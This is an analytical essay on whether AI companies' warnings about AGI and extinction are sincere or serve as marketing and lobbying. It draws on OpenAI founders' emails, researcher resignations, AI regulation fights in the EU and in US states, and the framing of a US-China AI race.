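Many of the messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Critics say that companies use the idea of a race to make restraint look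 pointless, but Altman was already using it in private before he had an AI company to promote.

Musk's fear of the competition also seems real. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that he found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That rule may be sensible in business, but it makes a race look closer than it is, even to the person following it.

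Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more cautious at first, telling Musk in the same month that "we lack key ideas" for building AI. By July 2017 he thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". That depended on finding the right algorithm, which he expected to take another two to four years, putting AGI at 2023 to 2025 at the earliest. He also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", chatbots would be convincing, and AI would prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions. Most of this had not happened by July 2020, though AI has since done some of it.

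Sutskever's private forecasts were as bold as the ones executives make in public, which counts against the idea that AGI was only a slogan. But he was writing to Musk, OpenAI's main donor, and the same email asked for a cluster of 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600 and warned that the plan would need "large amounts of capital". Altman's first email also went to a potential funder, a rich man who already feared AI and whom Altman hoped to recruit.

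Brockman's journal comes closer to having no audience. In November 2017, after talking with Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, he noted that Musk was not going to risk his own money or give up on Mars. Brockman went on, "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first", and would change everything, "then why not?" He was looking for a costly signal from Musk and didn't see one.

### Money and the moral high ground

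When the founders planned OpenAI's launch, they talked frankly about how the mission would sound. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft announcement and said he wanted to shift the conversation toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He thought this was also the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wanted the announcement to appeal more to the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us". He also thought $100 million in funding would sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, so he proposed announcing $1 billion. He said the commitment was real and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. Two years later, according to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that people named on the website had given nothing.

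Another example is the word "open" in the company's name. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that it meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AI came closer. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." Two months later, a *Wired* fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, and Brockman drafted an answer saying that the company might later hold back something dangerous. The public answer was honest about the limits of openness but did not mention recruitment.

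They also cared about when to support regulation publicly. Altman assured Musk in May 2015 that they would "aggressively support all regulation". In June he suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new lab was under way, then releasing it with a message beginning "now that we are doing this".

The clearest evidence that AGI forecasts attract money comes from an email Brockman sent Musk on January 31, 2018. He reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and wrote that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, "be perceived as" serving the research community, and put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" at other institutions. He also wrote that "it doesn't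 matter who wins if everyone dies".

That could be sincere concern or image management, and it is probably some of each. Brockman may have believed all of it, but he was also repeating Musk's own views to Musk, who was a donor. In notes from a call four months earlier, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk says that OpenAI must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". According to Brockman's own email, the "fig leaf" complaint was also Musk's.

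Brockman was blunter about money in his journal. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". At the trial, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked him why he hadn't donated most of it to the nonprofit. Brockman also testified that the mission had always been his first goal.

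The entry shows that Brockman wanted to be rich, but he could want that and still believe in AGI. OpenAI said in a 2024 account that the founders had realized in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Anyone who believed that had reason to want a for-profit company, as did anyone who wanted to make a billion dollars. Both aims gave Brockman reason to favor the same choice, and motivated beliefs usually form in that situation.

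In a September 2017 email titled "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever admitted that "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" had been driving their decisions. They hadn't pressed the question of who would control AGI because they expected their shares to be good enough. They compared this with the attitude of AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. By their own account, the prospect of money had led them to negotiate as if AGI weren't coming, rather than to exaggerate it.

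### Control

The founders' worst quarrel was over who would run the for-profit company they were planning. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly. In "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman told him that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to was a bad idea. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to staying.

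That exchange is hard to read as a performance, because people don't usually risk losing their main donor over control of something they think is imaginary. But people also fight over control of companies, and this one might be worth a fortune even if AGI never came. OpenAI, Musk's opponent in court, says that he wanted majority ownership partly to help him accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI.

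In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals and why the CEO title mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They had founded a company with Altman and spent weeks in private negotiations with him, and they still couldn't tell what he wanted. Someone who knows him only from essays and interviews has reason to doubt that they can tell either.

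At the trial, the founders' sworn testimony stayed close to their public statements. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Musk told the court he had "extreme concerns" about AI and that it could be smarter than any human as soon as next year. With the jury out of the room, the judge remarked that Musk, "despite these risks", was building a company in the same field. Under questioning, Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that his own company, xAI, has that risk too, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

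### Who chose the documents

Musk and OpenAI each published the passages that helped their side. Musk's filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavor. In the call notes OpenAI published in reply, Musk discussed how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". Both are for-profit companies, although a B-corp has a stated public purpose.

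Musk's lawyers also quoted Brockman's journal as saying that "it was a lie". In the longer passage, Brockman explains that he did not want to promise Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, because the promise would have been a lie if it became a B-corp three months later. He seems to be trying not to deceive Musk. But the context does less to excuse another line in the same entry, where Brockman writes that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

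OpenAI's longer extracts also have gaps, and in 2024 the company twice released emails it had selected. Some people also keep sensitive matters out of writing. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk with Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". The lack of a message calling AGI a sales pitch is therefore only weak evidence that nobody saw it that way. Most of these records date from 2015 to 2018, so they don't show what Brockman privately thought when he welcomed the AGI era in 2026.

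### Two statements in September 2026

For more recent evidence, outsiders depend mainly on current and former employees who speak up. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing them of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that can improve itself. He was leaving the AI industry altogether. His posts had 169 million views by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

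Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His time frame was longer than that of Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger's estimate was personal, and surveys are a better guide to how many of his colleagues share it.

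Coxon gave up some money by leaving when he did. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and that employees must stay for six before they get to keep their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had mainly wanted attention, he could have waited two months, kept the shares and posted much the same thing. His timing suggests that he felt some urgency or didn't care much about the shares, and either would make a marketing stunt less likely.

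He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest. If frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, his posts may have made him richer, and if it lowers their value, he hurt his own holding. Critics and defenders disagree about which effect it has, so his shares don't help to decide between them.

Coxon's four months at Anthropic also limit what he could know, so he is a better witness to what his colleagues believed than to anything Anthropic had done wrong. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" inside the industry, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Anyone who followed Musk's rule about overestimating competitors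 would develop that attitude.

Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up nothing comparable. Under the vesting rule Coxon described, employees who stay longer than six months would normally own shares, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* does not say how many Hubinger held. With an offering weeks away, he would have had reason to avoid scaring investors, unless he thought a warning would attract them. Axios reports that many people took his post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or "a calculated dose of fear marketing".

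### The charge of fear marketing

Marx generalizes the second of those readings, arguing that predictions of disaster and stories of AI agents escaping "generate press and impress potential investors", while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. On this view, readers should be slow to trust the industry's account of where its technology is heading.

The charge is stronger than it may first appear, because a warning that a product could kill everyone implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Coxon's advice, "do not underestimate the power of this technology", which would fit in an advertisement. Anthropic also has a reputation for caution, so the more dangerous AI seems, the more a customer may want to buy it from Anthropic. The company can hire people who are sincerely afraid and benefit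 from the attention they attract, without scripting what they say.

One common reply is that if talk of extinction sold AI, most AI companies would use it. In December 2024 the journalist Lovely (2024) reviewed technology leaders' statements on the subject in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly said that AI threatened human existence. The table combines Lovely's findings with estimates reported by Axios.

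| Leader | AI business at the time | On extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, xAI | Sells AI models | Has put the risk as high as 20% |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Sells AI models | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (2025) |
| Altman, OpenAI | Sells AI models | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" (2023) |
| Pichai, Google | Builds models for its own products and cloud | At some point humanity could lose control (2023) |
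| Nadella, Microsoft | Sells software and computing power | "Not at all worried about AGI showing up" (2023) |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Gives models away and sells advertising | Fear of a takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Bezos, Amazon | Sells computing power | The idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" (2018) |
| Huang, Nvidia | Sells chips | AI is "no different than how microwaves work" (2023) |

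This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against a strategy at particular companies, because they sell different things. A company that gives its models away, as Meta did, would have trouble justifying that if it also said they might end the world. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone and gains if they all keep buying. Anthropic can present itself as the careful choice. A reader made a similar point in reply to Lovely, that Microsoft benefited from lobbying both for open models, through its subsidiary GitHub, and for limits on powerful ones, through its partner OpenAI.

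But the table would look much the same if the warnings were sincere. People who feared AGI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, while Amazon and Microsoft were selling other things long before they had an interest in AGI. Private remarks by leaders who reassure the public can help distinguish sincerity from strategy.

Lovely reports two cases of executives' private views. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and asked him to tone down his warnings. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. So at least one chief executive privately thought that frightening talk was bad for business. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly believes that AI could kill everyone and has dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". If the report is right, his private view is far more alarming than what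 his company tells the public, whereas fear marketing would make the public statements more alarming than the private views.

Lovely also asked an employee of a leading AI company whether its founders took the danger seriously. The employee, who had discussed it with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", said the concern was "usually" genuine. An anonymous employee is not a neutral source, but the answer is consistent with the founders' emails.

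### When the warnings get louder

Lovely found that AI executives have tended to sound calmer when their companies need money, which is not what we would expect if their warnings were marketing. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying "I think it's going to be great", and his essay of September 2024, which appeared during a funding round, doesn't mention extinction. Amodei also published his most hopeful essay in 2024. Lovely argues that investors, lawyers and regulators press executives to sound calmer as their companies grow, but allows that the executives may also have changed their minds.

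Events in 2026 complicate this pattern. Amodei turned to the risks in January, and in September, shortly before Anthropic sold shares, he responded to Coxon by saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". A defender can no longer claim that executives go quiet whenever money is at stake. The timing has an innocent explanation: the models had become much more capable, and Coxon, not Anthropic, chose when he resigned. Anthropic also softened the message in its prospectus, the document investors were most likely to rely on.

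Warnings also came from outside the company about to sell shares. In the same week, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". OpenAI gained little from making a competitor's technology sound impressive, but it may have wanted to look as serious about safety as Anthropic did. The attention also had drawbacks for both companies. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers, and that Americans were already growing more negative about AI because of jobs and electricity bills.

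Defenders also point out that the fear of AI is older than the companies. The emails support this, since Altman and Musk were discussing the danger before OpenAI existed. The emails also show that within months the founders were using that shared concern to recruit researchers and raise money.

One version of Marx's charge still stands even if the insiders were sincere. Coxon may have meant everything he wrote, and Hubinger probably did too, while Anthropic benefited from seeming honest about the danger. Paddo observes that Amodei agreed with Coxon and then published a plan to keep building. A chief executive gives up little by agreeing with a critic if he doesn't have to change course.

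## What companies ask of governments

Amodei could agree with Coxon without committing Anthropic to anything. A company that lobbies has to be more specific and ask for a particular law, an amendment or no law at all. Outsiders can compare those requests with what its executives say publicly about AGI.

Critics make two charges about this lobbying and often treat them as one. The capture charge is that companies warn of catastrophe to win rules that burden their rivals. The distraction charge is that they do it to draw attention away from harms that AI is causing now. These charges imply different goals, since a company that wanted to burden its rivals would push for strict laws, while one that wanted to distract lawmakers would hope they passed no significant ones.

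### What each charge predicts

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture are describing a tactic economists call "raising rivals' costs." A hypothetical AI license costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a company that brings in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, explains that established companies can use such rules to gain pricing power or market share.

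The institute also describes how "Baptist" groups help industry lobbyists. The name comes from a theory about laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal liquor. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology. They convince lawmakers of the danger, and industry lobbyists then shape the rules in their own favor. The charge of regulatory capture can therefore be true even if everyone who warns about AI is sincere.

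In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Lindsay (2025) argues that the companies set to gain from AGI are asking for safety rules that will make it "conveniently harder for AI upstarts to compete". He names no bill, so this establishes only a motive.

*AGI Hype*, a post on a discussion forum, divides the charge that AGI talk distracts lawmakers into four cases. Lawmakers focus on either AGI or the narrower AI already in use, and AGI either arrives or doesn't. If it arrives, the effect on the industry is unclear whichever they chose. If it doesn't, a focus on existing AI produces rules that limit the industry's power, while a focus on AGI leaves companies free to sell ordinary products under loose rules. The post concludes that the industry's best strategy is to keep policy focused on AGI.

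This plan assumes that laws written with AGI in mind leave ordinary products alone, but a law requiring safety tests on every very large model would apply whether or not any of them was AGI. The plan also helps companies only if AGI never comes, so it makes most sense for executives who privately doubt their own forecasts. The emails between OpenAI's founders suggest that they didn't doubt theirs.

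| | To burden rivals | To distract from present harms | From sincere worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on catastrophic risk | Supports them, above all expensive ones | Praises the idea and resists the details | Supports them even at its own expense |
| Exemptions for small companies | Opposes them | Doesn't care | Accepts them if small companies pose little danger |
| Rules on copyright, bias or privacy | Supports them if rivals would suffer more | Opposes them | No clear prediction |
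| Private lobbying | At least as strict as the public statements | Weaker than the public statements | Matches the public statements |

A company might also simply dislike regulation, and its executives' warnings might have nothing to do with its lobbying. Its record would look much like the distraction column. To tell the two apart, one would need evidence that the warnings changed what lawmakers worked on. (Researchers have run experiments on whether warnings distract the public, which is a different audience.)

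### Washington and Brussels

On May 16, 2023, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licenses. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

Licensing is a classic way of keeping competitors out, so suspicion of Altman's licensing proposal was reasonable. But *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) records that he also said a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source developers or researchers, which was an odd request if he wanted to burden startups. Still, this leniency would not have helped a startup that grew big enough to threaten OpenAI, the kind of rival OpenAI had reason to worry about.

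Leach studied that hearing and five others held by the same subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She grouped the testimony into themes and found three beliefs that company witnesses expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI carries American values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman said that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach gives examples rather than counts, so it is hard to know how common this was, or whether the senators got their beliefs from these witnesses.

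She also argues that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI down or limit the companies' power. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's request for an agency that could revoke OpenAI's license. A better objection to the request is that Altman risked little by making it. He had no bill in front of him whose details he might have had to accept, and Congress did not create the agency.

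The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which puts the heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI lobbied to keep its own products out of that category. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) is based on documents that *Time* obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told officials in Brussels they were worried that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk. In September, the company sent a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, though it acknowledged that people could put the model to high-risk uses.

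In the white paper, OpenAI asked lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also asked for exemptions in employment and education for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", a new category that OpenAI supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's influence is hard to measure. OpenAI told *Time* that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goals.

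None of this fits the capture charge, because OpenAI fought strict duties on every general-purpose system, which would have been harder on startups than on a company with Microsoft behind it. The distraction charge fits better, because OpenAI was resisting rules on transparency and human oversight for products people were already using. But it made its case eight months before Altman's testimony and before the big public warnings of 2023. It argued that its products were safe enough, and it got its way without warning of catastrophe. The final Act, adopted in 2024, also put extra duties on the largest models because of "systemic risk", so in Europe, at least, worry about catastrophe led to more rules for the biggest companies.

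Sam Altman sounded more supportive of regulation in Washington than in Europe. In the same month that he asked US senators for AI licensing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He soon withdrew the remark. Someone can want one kind of law and dislike another, but Altman was more enthusiastic about a hypothetical licensing law than about the Act, which was already in draft.

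### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill much closer to what Altman had described. It would have required developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic dangers and to be able to shut them down. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out nearly every startup.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, the company argued that the federal government should handle the risks of advanced AI and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed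 its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against California's SB 1047, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The site warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

If the large companies wanted catastrophe laws to hurt smaller rivals, their opposition to this bill is puzzling. A defender of the capture charge could fairly answer that the bill exempted smaller rivals, so it wouldn't have served that purpose. But if so, lawmakers can write a catastrophe law that doesn't protect incumbents. The remedy for capture is then to set the threshold high enough to exempt smaller companies, and the warnings can be judged separately.

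OpenAI praised regulation in general and then resisted a particular bill, which fits the distraction column better. But its conduct is also consistent with its stated view that such rules should be federal. The obvious way to test these explanations is to look at what OpenAI requested when the federal government invited suggestions.

### OpenAI's requests in 2025

In early 2025, the Trump administration asked for proposals for its AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. The company wanted faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. It also wanted relief from state laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. The submission dropped OpenAI's earlier proposal for a licensing agency. OpenAI had argued that safety rules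 should be made in Washington. Either it had cared only about where the decision was made, or it had changed its mind about the rules.

Anthropic submitted its own recommendations the same month. It expected extremely capable AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and it asked for government testing of models, tighter controls on chip exports, and a large amount of new electricity for data centers. Both companies thought AGI, or something like it, was close, but their forecasts did not determine what they asked for.

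In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and said that staying ahead would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called this "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. In 2023 he had spoken to a subcommittee led by Democrats who wanted to talk about safety. In 2025 the chairman was the Republican Ted Cruz, who said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the leading Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also wanted to win, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes.

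By 2025 Altman had also become calmer in public about extinction, so he may have dropped his request for licensing because his beliefs had changed. But by his own account AGI was nearer than it had been in 2023, so someone who thought licensing necessary then would need a reason to drop it. His audience's preferences are a more obvious reason than anything he said about the technology.

### State laws and political money

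In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters relied heavily on the argument that the United States had to compete with China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times* and proposed a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. In December, President Trump tried a different form of federal preemption by issuing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

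The industry then put money into elections. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). According to Transformer, it raised over $100 million to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would let China gain AI superiority. Meta set up two super PACs of its own. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation.

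In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not and asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

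| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Opposed it | Sought amendments, then gave it cautious support |
| Relief from state laws (2025) | Asked for it | Opposed the ten-year moratorium |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Asked for other regimes to count as compliance | Endorsed it |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Spoke in favor, while calling for a national law | Spoke in favor, while calling for a national law |

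OpenAI has praised the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, has donated to Leading the Future. The first candidate that group set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act. Although Brockman was spending as a private citizen, a legislator considering an AI bill would probably pay more attention to the $100 million than to a company statement.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is limited evidence of sincerity. The company already published a safety framework of the kind the law requires, so it was asking the state to make others do what it did anyway. Illinois's SB 315 is more demanding. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Audits take away some of a company's control over what outsiders learn, so backing SB 315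 would be a better sign of sincerity than backing SB 53.

### What people close to the lobbying see

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked experts how companies influence AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with people from government, research and civil society. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Their definition of regulatory capture is broader than the one in the capture charge. It covers any policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, which can include a law that is too weak or the absence of a law.

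Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said that AI developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers to entry because they had yet to make a commercial success of their products. The other said that such barriers didn't matter when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. AI developers have since had commercial success, so the first reason no longer holds and the study is worth repeating.

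In a subtler version of the capture charge, a former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its own costs stay the same while competitors have to operate "at that level". Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this description, but so would support from a company that sincerely thought its own practices were the minimum acceptable.

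When asked about methods, interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy and 10 for influence over academic research. Companies regularly told policymakers that America had to avoid regulation to win an AI arms race. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, complained that generating text and images drew so much attention that police, military and surveillance uses could go ignored. Critics of AI doom warnings rarely mention this kind of distraction, which doesn't depend on predictions of catastrophe.

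These are impressions from 17 interviews. Wei and colleagues also showed interviewees a list of methods before asking which mattered, which may have shaped the counts. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy at that point, though many disliked how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues observe that accusations of capture can be insincere, especially when they come from companies with something to gain, and give Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

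### Sacks against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of this kind came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI. After Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

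Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its requirements, that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic preferred one national standard to many state ones.

The point about the threshold is the strongest, because anyone can check it against the law. SB 53 mostly leaves startups alone, and the companies it binds include Google and Meta, which can afford compliance at least as easily as Anthropic can. Sacks could still argue that frightening talk encourages other states to pass worse laws without such a threshold. The point about customers is weaker, because a company can be glad to sell to thousands of startups and still fear the two or three that build competing models.

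Sacks was not a neutral judge. Transformer lists the AI developers Meta, Amazon and Musk's xAI among his investments. Those investments don't refute what he said about Anthropic, any more than Anthropic's revenue refutes what Clark said about AI. His charge fails in the case of SB 53 because of the law's provisions.

The distraction charge hardly applies to this dispute. Anthropic asked for binding rules on catastrophic risk and then accepted them, so it was not using the subject to keep lawmakers from acting. But its support for SB 53 doesn't show how it would treat a bill on copyright or bias, where its interests are much closer to OpenAI's.

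### The race with China

Sacks and Amodei did agree that America must stay ahead of China. That argument makes competition between companies a matter of national security, so a regulator who slows one company down appears to be helping an adversary. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the argument a cover for concentrating power and funding. The institute says it lets companies present themselves as "too strategically important to fail".

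Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned about the language of an AI race before most of today's arguments existed. They thought that both talk of a race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict between countries more likely. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, such as China's announcement of its ambitions for global leadership, but suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration instead. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone being insincere, because people who sincerely believe in a race can start one as easily as people who talk about it to sell something.

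Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further. In a later paper, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that the actual race to AGI is between "predominantly US-headquartered companies". He also co-authored the research behind Transformer's article, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) relies on his conclusion, so these sources agree partly because they all draw on his work.

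#### Is China racing to AGI?

Most of the evidence that China has no serious state project to build AGI comes from what its government has published and built. Its main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and concentrates on spreading AI through industry to strengthen the economy. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious AGI project would need. Chinese developers also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI raised around $2 billion from investors and its public offering, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Even the usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a widely useful technology more than a superweapon.

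Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, China says it will explore ways to develop general AI but doesn't commit to a particular route. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI, and a report that the authorities told leading AI figures to avoid traveling to the United States. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers.

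This is good evidence that Chinese companies want AGI and that their government wants a strong AI industry, but it doesn't show that the state is trying to reach AGI first. Published plans wouldn't reveal a secret program, but the computing power for one would be hard to hide. The low spending is ambiguous because American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy at any price.

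The US government has also acted inconsistently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which is strange during a race for superintelligence. The paper also warns that China may come to feel it has to race if Americans keep insisting that China is already racing.

#### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, doubt that anyone could win an AI race. They argue that competition in AI, unlike a race, doesn't end, and that whatever the leader learns soon leaks out. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept quiet about the method, but the release still showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Going faster may therefore speed up rivals too. In some fields, such as stealth aircraft and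 advanced chipmaking machines, the leaders have kept their advantage for decades, but Arbel and Tokson think that is because those fields depend more on factories and manufacturing know-how than on ideas.

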